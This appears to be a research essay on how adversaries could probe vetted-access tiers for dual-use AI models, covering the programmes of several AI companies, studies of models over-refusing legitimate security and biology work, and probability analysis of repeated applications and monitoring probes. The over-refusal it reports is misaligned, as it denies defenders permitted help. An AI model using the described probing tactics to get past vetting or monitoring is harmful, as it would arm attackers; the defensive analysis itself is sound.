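# Probing attacks on vetted access to dual-use AI capabilities

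## What is a vetted-access tier, and what does it mean to probe one?

A vetted-access tier gives only approved applicants access to an AI model with fewer refusals or stronger capabilities than the public gets. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such tiers, chiefly for cybersecurity and biology, where an ability that protects people can also harm them. Probing a tier means applying to it in order to learn how the company chooses whom to admit. Anyone who can apply more than once can learn something about how it chooses.

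Suppose an AI company has a tier that lets vetted customers write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. A criminal group that wants access files five applications under five names. The company refuses four and approves one. On paper, the approved applicant looked much like the others, except for an employer in the security business and a year-old account with the company. The group now has access and some evidence of what the company approves. It cannot yet tell whether the employer or the old account made the difference, or whether a tired reviewer let the application through. A few more applications may settle that, and then the group can send more people of the kind that passes. Researchers described the same tactic against airport passenger screening two decades ago.

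### Why companies began to vet

A dual-use capability can be used for both protection and harm. For example, security teams write exploits to test their own systems, while thieves use them to break into other people's. The request often looks the same in both cases. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone who plans to patch the code or attack it.

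A company that cannot tell attackers from defenders could refuse everyone, but defenders would then lose help with legitimate work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of all the requests, but 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. The models date from 2024, so these rates may be out of date.

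In the competition, students who said they had permission, for instance because they were on the blue team (the defending side), were refused more often than students who did not, 21.8% against 11.6%. When the researchers removed such statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models treat a claim of authority as a trick because attackers make the same claim. That would be reasonable, since an unsupported sentence in a chat proves nothing about the person who typed it. For the claim to count, somebody has to check it outside the chat.

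Biologists have a similar complaint, with newer evidence. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine analyses adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that hid a hazard in an attached file. One routine task was to design molecules that bind a cobra toxin, a step towards antivenom. Refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hidden hazards, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused more of one set also tended to refuse more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), which the researchers attribute to surface wording. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider spread in May 2026, when 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same 141 prompts about protein design.

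*BioTIER* (2026), a test of 52 models, is more encouraging. Its results indicate that models can refuse more in high-risk areas without refusing more across biology as a whole, and most of the models answered the great majority of harmless questions. These findings can be reconciled with those of BioSecBench-Refusal, because many of that benchmark's routine tasks use the vocabulary of virology or toxicology and so resemble high-risk requests. Caution therefore seems to hinder mostly people who work in or near those fields, who are the natural customers of a vetted tier. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a public assistant and a platform for verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard, and OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers".

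### From proposal to programmes

Exceptions for trusted users slightly predate the programmes that made them well known. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. These include classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses while the model is running. Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers' restrictions on model output.

In the same month the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made a general case for treating users differently. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* introduced the term "differential access" for a strategy of tilting cybersecurity towards defence by shaping who gets advanced AI capabilities. It set out three approaches, which grow stricter as the capability grows more dangerous:

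- **Promote Access**, for lower-risk capabilities: the developer spreads the tool as widely as it can, through open release or active help to defenders.
- **Manage Access**, for medium-risk capabilities: the developer controls distribution and favours certain defenders.
- **Deny by Default**, for the highest-risk capabilities: only a few selected defenders get in.

Even the strictest approach allows for giving some defenders access, because attackers may steal, build or download a comparable tool, and defenders who have never used one would then be worse off. Most vetted-access tiers are a form of Manage Access. One of the proposal's example schemes would block requests for proof-of-concept exploits from ordinary users but allow them from security researchers who had identified themselves.

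OpenAI launched something close to that on February 5, 2026, called Trusted Access for Cyber. It argued that its restrictions had hindered good-faith work because intent is hard to infer from a request. Individuals could now verify their identity to get fewer refusals, which the programmer Willison (2026) noted involved a photo of a government ID. Researchers who needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

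Three restricted releases followed within ten days in April. On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had no plans for a general release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Defenders benefited greatly from the same ability. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June.

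On April 14, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would extend its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added tiers and gave only the highest one access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to refuse less security work. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Two days later, OpenAI announced a specialised biology research model in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). It was at first available only to qualified business customers in the United States that could show a beneficial use, proper oversight and secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) also reported researchers' warnings that people could misuse models trained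 on biological data to design pathogens. Both companies have since widened their programmes.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that managed access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tools, but also sharply divides those who have the capability from those who do not. Each hospital or lone researcher left without it is a reason to widen access. A company with 50 partners can know each of them, so a stranger who claims to be Cisco is unlikely to be admitted. But a company that admits thousands has to rely on features of applicants that it can check quickly and in bulk, and a stranger can try to present those.

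### Profiles, probes and errors

Those features make up the applicant profile, which is everything a screener (a person or software) sees: identity, employer, credentials, stated purpose and account history. The form for OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, for example, requires details of the applicant's organisation and the proposed use.

A probe is an application or request made partly to learn how screening decisions are made. Most probers would also be glad to get access, so a probe can look exactly like an ordinary application.

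A prober learns from feedback, which is everything an applicant can observe about a decision, including the outcome, the reasons given, the delay, the tier granted and any later removal. An applicant can learn something even from a polite form letter. On the *Request access* page for GPT-Rosalind's research preview, for example, organisations could learn that a member of OpenAI's team would review their submission and that those it could not admit might be eligible later.

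Screeners make two kinds of error. The false rejection rate is the share of honest applications that the vetting refuses, and the false acceptance rate is the share of adversary applications that it approves. Take an invented tier with 1,000 honest applicants and 10 adversaries:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Adversary applicants | 2 | 8 | 10 |

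In this example, the company refused 100 of 1,000 honest applicants, a false rejection rate of 10%, and approved 2 of 10 adversaries, a false acceptance rate of 20%. The list of approved users looks good because 900 of the 902 are honest, but one adversary in five got through. If a stricter check stopped one of the two adversaries and doubled the honest refusals, the company would turn away another 100 honest applicants to keep out one more adversary. That may well be worth it for a tool that can take down a power grid, but it is harder to defend for one that explains old malware.

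No real operator can fill in this table, because adversaries do not label themselves. A worse problem is that the 20% depends on both the vetting and the particular ten adversaries who applied. Suppose the next ten all copy the profile that passed, and the company approves six of them under the same rules. The false acceptance rate triples to 60%, while the results for honest applicants do not change. An operator who still relied on the rate measured in the first round would greatly underestimate the share of adversaries being approved.

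### What a prober may want

Some adversaries want one approved account for a single job, and they may not need to learn anything to get it. If each application independently has a 20% chance of being approved, five applications give a 67% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.8⁵). This is persistence more than probing, and the access lasts only until the company closes the account.

A repeatable recipe is worth more. By a recipe I would be tempted to mean a forged document, but the

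 term covers any description of an applicant profile that the vetting approves reliably. It outlives the accounts it produces: when the company closes one, the group opens another, and it can pass the recipe on to others. Finding it takes several applications and some patience, and every application is a chance for the company to notice that the same people are behind them. The group with five applicants was after a recipe from the moment it began to compare the one that passed with the four that failed.

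Other adversaries want to know what the monitoring detects after approval. OpenAI tells its life-science customers that it will keep watching for abuse, and in April it warned that its permissive cyber models might come with limits on zero data retention, an arrangement that gives the company little view of what a customer does. An adversary with an approved account can probe the monitoring by sending requests partly to see which ones lead to a warning or a closure. If the company closes the account within a day, it stops a group that meant to use the account, but it also shows a group that was studying the monitoring roughly where the limit is.

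### How probing differs from jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model gives an answer it would normally refuse. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field while the safeguards are still running. Someone who probes the vetting targets the admission decision instead of the safeguards, and if they succeed, the company itself lowers the safeguards for them.

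Probing is also slower than jailbreaking. A jailbreaker can try many wordings in an afternoon from one account, whereas a prober needs a plausible applicant for each attempt and may wait days for an answer. Anthropic expects to fix jailbreaks quickly by generating imitations of the ones it finds and training a new classifier on them. But a company that discovers a leaked recipe for getting admitted has to change whom it admits, which will also affect honest applicants who fit the same profile.

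An adversary may still have to get past the vetting and then the model's safeguards. OpenAI, for example, blocks weapons-related answers even for institutions it has approved for life-science work.

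## What do today's programmes ask for, and what do they tell applicants?

As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run vetted-access tiers for cybersecurity, and OpenAI also runs tiers for biology. Each company publishes some of what it looks for in an applicant and much less about how it decides. The rules also change quickly. Anthropic replaced its single level of cyber access with three in October, and OpenAI changed the terms for its specialised biology model three times in the seven weeks to October 30. A method of getting approved that works one month may therefore fail the next, even if the company hasn't noticed it.

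### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic says that most developers do not need special access, because its ordinary models will review code and help to patch known flaws. Its programme is for people whose security work the models would otherwise block. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
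|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

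A penetration test is an attack made with the system owner's permission, and a red team is a group that carries out such attacks. Some activities, including extortion and election interference, are forbidden in every tier.

An individual who wants Defense Access must provide a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may also need to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. It must also attest that it has certain security controls, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Anthropic will tighten these security requirements on December 15.

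Red Team Access requires more, and the evidence depends on the type of applicant. An established testing firm can be considered on the strength of a single credential in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without one needs several weaker pieces of evidence, including a business registration at least a year old and proof of recent client work. In-house corporate red teams and government red teams have separate lists of evidence. Anthropic warns that matching a description does not guarantee approval.

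Some of this evidence is much harder to fake than the rest. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. A false claim of accreditation would therefore work only if the applicant deceived the issuing body or Anthropic did not check. But for security controls, Anthropic relies on the organisation's own account, at least at the application stage. These controls probably do more to stop thieves from taking over an honest customer's account than to expose a dishonest customer.

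For Specialized Access, an organisation must show that it has authority to test critical systems, and must explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each of these applications in depth with the US government. Anthropic does not say what the government contributes, though an agency may well have information about an applicant that a company cannot get.

Applicants receive a decision or a request for more information by email, and can check their status online. Those who apply for a higher tier but qualify for a lower one get the lower tier while the review continues. An organisation that applies for Specialized Access might therefore receive Defense Access within days, then wait weeks for a decision on Specialized Access. Red Team reviews were taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand.

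An applicant whom Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days, and the company recommends doing so if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. If Anthropic always met its two-day target, an applicant who reapplied seven days after every refusal would get about 40 decisions a year on Defense Access. At two weeks per review, the same applicant would get about 17 a year on Red Team Access. A group with five identities could get five times as many, but it would have to submit identity documents for each one and risk Anthropic connecting them.

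Repeated applications can also be innocent. A company's Claude account and its account for the API (the interface through which software uses the model) count as separate organisations, and each needs its own application. Anthropic tells customers who were approved for the wrong account to apply again. Applicants cannot edit or withdraw a submitted application, but they can download a copy, so both honest applicants and probers can keep an exact record of what they sent.

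Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems. A security firm that wants to use the models for clients needs a further approval for each service or product, and each approval takes about a week. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that would let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves. Without that limit, one approved firm could give access to any number of people Anthropic had not vetted.

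Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. To help detect such activity, it requires most customers in the programme to let it retain their data, though some organisations are exempt.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak, the company's set of security products, and has two tiers, Blue and Red. *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) reported their introduction in August. The tiers roughly follow an earlier division between verified users of the main model and a smaller group with a more permissive one. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) described that division in May.

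OpenAI's May announcement compared responses to a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in web software. The ordinary model refused. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets and used it to break into a local test server.

Blue now reduces refusals on several of OpenAI's general models, for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Customers need Red for reduced refusals on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Red also includes a specialised model called GPT-5.6 Cyber, but the stronger GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. OpenAI accepts applications for Red only from organisations, though it says some individuals may have access as an exception.

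An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and emailed login codes. They also need a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI checks the plan and the account's security before the applicant can start identity verification. Existing users had until October 1 to comply, a month longer than OpenAI first allowed.

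These requirements make it harder to bypass the application process by stealing an approved account. They may also add a little to the cost of each false identity. But having a key doesn't show that its owner means well, so OpenAI still has to judge that in some other way.

Organisations follow a separate process. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says they first fill in a form, then verify their business through Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI also checks eligibility and suitability itself, and tells the organisation whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both. Governments apply through another route.

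OpenAI describes only broadly what it considers in these reviews. The factors include identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". OpenAI may ask about an organisation's security capabilities and planned work but, unlike Anthropic, it does not publish lists of acceptable credentials. It also does not set a target for how long a review should take.

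What OpenAI tells applicants about a failed application depends on where it failed. If the problem is a missing key or the wrong plan, OpenAI shows them which requirement is unmet. If identity verification fails, they may get another attempt, but Support will neither override the result nor "provide details about the checks behind" it. This distinction seems sensible, because an honest person can buy the right key, and telling them to do so reveals almost nothing about how OpenAI decides whom to trust.

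Applicants can still learn something from the order of the steps. A person who fails at identity verification knows that the plan and the key were acceptable. An organisation that completes Persona's check and is then turned down has reason to suspect that OpenAI's own assessment was the cause, although Persona's findings may have contributed.

Successful applicants can quickly check what access they have. OpenAI gives organisations a sample request, based on the same web flaw as its May demonstration, for testing their new access. It says changes to an API project take up to about 15 minutes to apply. It also warns that a refusal does not prove access is missing, since the settings may be wrong or the request may be forbidden even with access.

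Someone who loses access similarly can't conclude that OpenAI has caught them. OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval because they no longer have a qualifying key, and it has also removed access from some Blue accounts because of an error in its own verification process.

### OpenAI's biology programmes

OpenAI has two main routes for biologists, and both accept only organisations. The first offers its general models for legitimate life-science work. OpenAI asks for a complete and accurate application, verifiable identity and authority to apply, a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and willingness to provide more documents on request.

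The organisation also makes promises about its management, including that it has ways to report misconduct and someone responsible for overseeing the programme. It agrees to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. Giving false information is a material breach of contract, and OpenAI can suspend access without a refund or pursue legal remedies. These penalties are a serious threat to a university or a drug company, but would matter much less to a shell company whose owners expected to abandon it within a month.

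The second route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, the life-science model that OpenAI opened to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two tiers. The Discovery tier is meant for everyday tasks such as analysing data and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. The Research tier gives a more limited group of organisations the most capable version, and approval for Discovery does not extend to Research.

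Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes the technical document that OpenAI released with the newest version on October 30. The article reports that this version has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI added no training and changed only what the model will answer and who may use it.

On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, the new version of Rosalind refused 9.4% of questions and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. The previous Rosalind refused only 1.8%, so newer models are not always more permissive. Requests for help with biological weapons are still not allowed. An adversary who got access would therefore mostly gain permission to ask questions that a widely used model could answer but often refuses.

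According to Infobae, organisations must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use, good governance and control over who gets access. Those outside government also go through business verification and compliance checks. A separate route for government bodies covers approved uses in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. Customers must have a qualified person review the model's results before using them to guide experiments or important decisions.

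In October OpenAI added a route for academics, announced in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. It is currently for laboratories at US universities, and the head of the laboratory or a designated lead must apply. OpenAI points out that a university email address does not extend one laboratory's approval to another. OpenAI therefore vets each laboratory separately, and a large university may contain hundreds of them.

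Companies and other institutions can follow their applications online. After a successful review, a verified owner or administrator must still accept the terms and authorise activation before anyone can use the model. OpenAI asks applicants with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in their notice, and to check for an existing application before submitting another. It sets no waiting period between attempts, but says a new submission does not guarantee approval.

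### Google's Fairwind Program

Google has been more selective and less explicit about its criteria. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) reported in July that the company was restricting a new cyber model to governments and trusted partners and had not published its selection criteria. Six weeks later, Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) announced a formal scheme with more than 650 partners. The scheme gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others depend on.

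Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that Google checks organisations' backgrounds, including their security history and "record of ethical operations". Partners may give access only to staff who work in security, and must track how those staff use it. Permitted work includes analysing malware and running authorised attack simulations.

To apply, an organisation contacts its account team at Google Cloud, the company's business computing service. This is likely to slow down a prober, who would need a plausible customer relationship for every identity, which is much more than a public web form requires.

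Google promises to respond to "eligible partners who meet our criteria" as soon as it can. An applicant who does not meet the criteria may hear nothing, and for some time could not tell a refusal from a slow review. But an account manager might tell a customer the answer, so I would not count on silence as a safeguard.

Governments appear in these schemes mostly as customers. In Anthropic's top tier, the US government also helps to decide who gets in.

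### What an applicant can observe

The table compares the feedback each programme offers. "Not stated" means the company's description of the programme does not address the point. Applicants may learn more from the messages they receive.

| Programme | Published criteria | Possible outcomes | Speed | Reasons for refusal | Retry rule | Stated consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | Detailed lists of evidence | Refusal or one of three tiers | Two days, two weeks or no target | Not stated | After seven days | Keeps ordinary models and any lower tier |
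| OpenAI, Daybreak for individuals | Exact for account security, broad otherwise | Refusal or Blue | Not stated | Names security faults, gives no details of identity checks | If the site offers another attempt | Can still use ChatGPT |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for organisations | Broad factors | Refusal, Blue or Red, with GPT-6 Cyber separate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, general models for biology | Four requirements and a set of promises | Refusal or approval | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
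| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Broad requirements | Refusal, Discovery or Research | Not stated | Notice gives next steps | May resubmit, no waiting period stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Fairwind | Priority sectors and background checks | Admission or refusal, possibly silence | No set time | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic tells applicants the most, which saves honest ones guesswork but may also help adversaries. But even Anthropic lists only what to submit and doesn't explain how reviewers weigh it, so two firms could send the same kinds of document and get different answers without knowing why.

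Applicants can also infer something from published decision times. If most Defense Access decisions arrive within two days, an applicant who has waited ten may guess that a person is looking more closely at the application. That guess could easily be wrong, because a backlog would cause the same delay.

None of the programmes lists a penalty for an honest application that fails. That is fair to honest people, who sometimes choose the wrong account or forget a document. It also means a prober's main effort and expense come before the decision, in obtaining identities, companies and credentials that will pass a check. A refusal may make these unusable in later applications if the provider keeps a record of them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says whether it compares new applications with ones it has refused.

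The companies' descriptions of these programmes also give no acceptance rates, either overall or by type of applicant, which makes a single decision hard to interpret. If a tier approves 95% of accredited testing firms, a refusal suggests that something was wrong with the firm, but if it approves half of them, a refusal may mean very little. An outside auditor has the same difficulty, and would also want to know how many approved applicants later turned out to be adversaries.

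The companies also do not say whether they deliberately use chance when assessing applications, for instance by sending a random sample for closer review. Anthropic's warning that suitable evidence does not guarantee approval is equally consistent with a lottery and with ordinary human judgement. Some chance is probably involved anyway, since two reviewers can disagree about the same application. Google gives a figure of 650 approved partners but not the number of organisations that applied, so nobody outside the company can calculate an approval rate.

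## How can repeated applications reveal who passes?

A group can learn which of its members a screener lets through by sending them one at a time and comparing the results, without knowing the screening rules or the overall approval rate. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) showed how a patient terrorist group could use this method to make a secret airport profiling system catch fewer attackers than random selection would. Most of the paper's reasoning carries over to AI tiers, except that an approved applicant gains the access the group was after, while a passenger who isn't flagged gains only information.

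### Flags that passengers can see

In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration deployed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system, or CAPS. A White House commission had recommended separating the great majority of passengers, who posed little risk, from a small minority who deserved more attention. CAPS compared each passenger's ticket-buying history with a secret profile and calculated a "threat index". It flagged the highest-scoring passengers on each flight, somewhere between the top 3% and 8%. It also flagged a few people at random, because the commission did not want the system to single out any one group.

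The government kept the profile secret so that criminals could not avoid fitting it. But passengers could easily see the effects of a flag. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, security staff might search a flagged passenger's hand luggage, question them, send them to a separate line or walk them to the gate. Charles Simonyi, a senior engineer at Microsoft, had realised years earlier that his airline had marked him, because staff unpacked all his bags trip after trip. A passenger who walked straight through could conclude that they had not been flagged.

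Chakrabarti and Strauss described how a group could use this. It sends a member on an ordinary flight, unarmed and with no plan to do harm, and notes whether CAPS flags them. If so, it sends someone else. Once a member consistently avoids flags, the group assigns that person the real attack. It never learns what is in the profile or why this member passes. The name "Carnival Booth" comes from the fairground stall where anyone can step up and see if they are a winner.

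### How much the group gains

The students compared two airports that can each search 8% of passengers thoroughly. One chooses all 8% at random, while the other uses the profile to choose 6% and chooses 2% at random. The students arbitrarily assumed that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and that the basic screening everyone else goes through catches one 25% of the time.

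With random selection, the chance of catching an attacker is:

0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 29%

With profiling, it depends on *c*, the chance that the profile flags the attacker:

0.75 × 0.02 + 0.75*c* + 0.25 × (0.98 − *c*) = 26% + 0.5*c*

The two airports do equally well when *c* is 6%. If the group sends someone without testing them first, *c* might be 50%, and the profiling airport would catch that person 51% of the time, far more often than the airport that selects at random. But if the group has found a member whom the profile never flags, *c* is zero and the profiling airport catches only 26%. Chakrabarti and Strauss call this four percentage points worse than random selection, though by their own figures the difference is three.

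The gap is small because basic screening catches a quarter of attackers at either airport. It equals the six percentage points of searches wasted by profiling, multiplied by the difference between the catch rates of thorough searches and basic screening, or 6 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 3 percentage points. If thorough searches always worked and basic screening never did, the random airport would catch 8% of attackers and the profiling airport 2%. A group therefore gains most from probing when almost all of the protection comes from choosing the right people to check closely.

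The students' figures also suggest that improving basic screening would be a better use of money than either method of selection. When they raised its catch rate from 25% to 40%, the airport using random selection caught 42.8% of attackers, a gain of almost 14 points. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a stronger check on every applicant.

No group can test its members forever, so *c* will not quite reach zero. To find out how many test flights a group would need, Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each setting. On every test flight, CAPS compared the group's member with 75 other passengers with randomly drawn scores. Terrorists averaged 50 against other passengers' 30 in some runs, and 70 against 20 in others that represented a much better profile. The group kept trying new recruits until one had completed the required number of flights without a flag.

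Profiling did worse than random selection once the group required four unflagged flights. When it required six, the threat index was useless for identifying the attacker. The better profile made little difference to either result.

A simpler, invented example shows why a few flights can be enough. Suppose the profile flags half of the group's members on 90% of their flights and the other half on 2%, and the group does not know who is in which half.

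| Test flights without a flag | Chance the member is in the rarely flagged half | Chance the profile flags the next flight | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 46% | 49% |
| 1 | 91% | 10% | 31% |
| 2 | 99% | 3% | 27% |

A member whom the profile usually flags has a 10% chance of getting through one flight without being flagged and a 1% chance of getting through two. After a member gets through two, the group can be almost certain that it has found someone the profile usually misses, and the airport would do better with random selection. Chakrabarti and Strauss's simulated groups needed more flights, probably because their members' scores varied smoothly and some were close to the cut-off.

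### What the argument assumes

Probing works only if the profile stays the same between the test flights and the attack. Chakrabarti and Strauss thought it would, because the Department of Justice reviewed it only periodically. The group also needs members whom the profile treats differently. The students pointed to the varied backgrounds of known terrorists, and noted that CAPS had failed to flag the luggage of 10 of the 19 hijackers on September 11. They also assumed that terrorist groups have the money and patience for test flights, and cited press reports that the hijackers had rehearsed on the same flights they later attacked.

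Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that the group loses almost nothing by running a test. An unarmed passenger has done nothing illegal, so even a thorough search should not lead to an arrest unless the police already want that person. But every test takes time and may attract attention. One reply to the students is that this could discourage some groups from attacking at all.

In Chakrabarti and Strauss's calculation, profiling does worse than random selection only against a group that can test its members and has at least one whom the profile flags less than 6% of the time. Profiling does better against a lone attacker who resembles earlier ones, and the students accept that even a crude profile could stop many individuals. The calculation therefore does not support their claim that any system of this kind is bound to be less secure than random selection.

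Some checks are also hard to probe safely. Chakrabarti and Strauss observe that a group cannot find out whether a scanner detects its bomb without taking a bomb to the airport, where a failed test ends in an arrest. AI vetting has a milder version of this problem. An applicant can learn whether an older account helps without doing anything suspicious, but they have to submit a forged accreditation to learn whether the company notices it.

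### From flights to accounts

A vetted AI access tier resembles CAPS in the ways that matter most for probing, because the company keeps at least part of its decision rule private but each applicant sees the result.

The main difference is that an approved application gives the group access immediately, and that access normally lasts until the company revokes it. An unflagged flight only tells the group something about one member. The group still has to carry out the attack, and CAPS will screen that member again on the day. IAPS suggested that a developer could require approved users to revalidate regularly, or could end their access once they had finished a particular project. Under either rule, the group would have to pass vetting again to keep its access.

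An AI company also has less scope than an airport to hide its decisions. The students recommended that airports disguise flags, for instance by quietly putting some checked bags through a slower, more detailed scanner. But a company cannot hide an approval from a customer who is supposed to use it, so it can hide only related details, such as the reasons for the decision or how closely it will watch the account.

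A group that wants only one account can stop applying after its first approval, so finding a repeatable way to pass is useful only if the group wants more accounts or has to replace closed ones.

Suppose that 5% of a group's applications pass when it knows nothing, so that each account takes 20 applications on average. After another 40 applications spent on experiments, the group finds a recipe that passes 60% of the time. The average number of applications it needs then depends on how many accounts it wants:

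| Accounts wanted | Without a recipe | With a recipe, including the 40 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 42 |
| 2 | 40 | 43 |
| 3 | 60 | 45 |
| 10 | 200 | 57 |

Finding the recipe is worthwhile if the group needs at least three accounts. The threshold would be slightly lower if the group could also use the one or two accounts that the company would probably approve during the experiments. If a company rarely closes accounts, most groups have little reason to look for a recipe, but only because they keep the access they already have.

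### The chance that at least one applicant passes

The earlier example of a persistent group, with five applications at a 20% chance each, is one case of a general formula. Let *a* be the chance that the company approves any one applicant. Each applicant then has a chance of 1 − *a* of being refused. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the company refuses all *n* applicants is (1 − *a*)ⁿ, so the chance that it approves at least one is:

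1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

Here are the results for a company that approves 5% of adversary applications and a stricter one that approves 1%:

| Applicants | *a* = 5% | *a* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

At a false acceptance rate of 5%, a group with 20 applicants would probably get at least one accepted, and a group with 50 almost certainly would. A group needs 14 applicants for an even chance of getting past the first company and 69 for the stricter one, so making the vetting five times stricter forces the group to find about five times as many applicants. Whether that stops the group depends on how hard each applicant is to produce, since fifty companies with a year of trading history are much harder to obtain than fifty email addresses.

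Each further applicant also adds less than the one before. If each has a 5% chance of passing, the first adds five percentage points to the group's chance of success, while the fiftieth adds 0.4 points, because an earlier applicant will usually have passed already.

### When decisions are correlated

Independence is a strong assumption. If all 20 applicants claim to work for similar firms and submit similar evidence, a reviewer who doubts one will probably doubt the others. In the extreme case, the company accepts that kind of evidence from all 20 applicants or from none, and the chance that at least one passes is 5%, however many the group sends.

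Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the vetting has a gap, meaning that it approves 41% of applicants with the group's profile. Otherwise it approves 1% of them. The average is still 5% (0.1 × 41% + 0.9 × 1%), but the chance of at least one approval is much lower than the simple formula gives:

| How the decisions are related | 20 applicants | 50 applicants |
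|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 92% |
| Possible gap in the vetting | 26% | 46% |
| All applicants share one fate | 5% | 5% |

This is not peculiar to the numbers chosen. Whenever applicants share a pass rate that the group does not know, uncertainty about that rate lowers the chance of at least one approval below what the average rate would suggest. A rate above the average helps the group less than an equally large shortfall hurts it, because at the higher rate it would often have had several approvals when it needed only one. (In mathematical terms, (1 − *a*)ⁿ is a convex function of *a*, and the result follows from Jensen's inequality.)

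Correlation does not reduce the average number of approvals, which for 20 applicants is one in all three cases. When there is a gap, the group can expect about eight approvals at once; otherwise it will usually get none. An operator who looked only at the average false acceptance rate could not tell a tier that lets in one adversary from each group from one that occasionally lets in many members of a group at once.

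Correlation also makes each approval more informative. If the decisions were independent and every applicant had a 5% chance, the group's next applicant would still have a 5% chance after an approval. In the example with a possible gap, a single approval raises the probability of a gap from 10% to 82%, and the next applicant with the same profile has a 34% chance. Three refusals in a row would instead lower the probability of a gap from 10% to about 2%, and the group would do better to try another profile.

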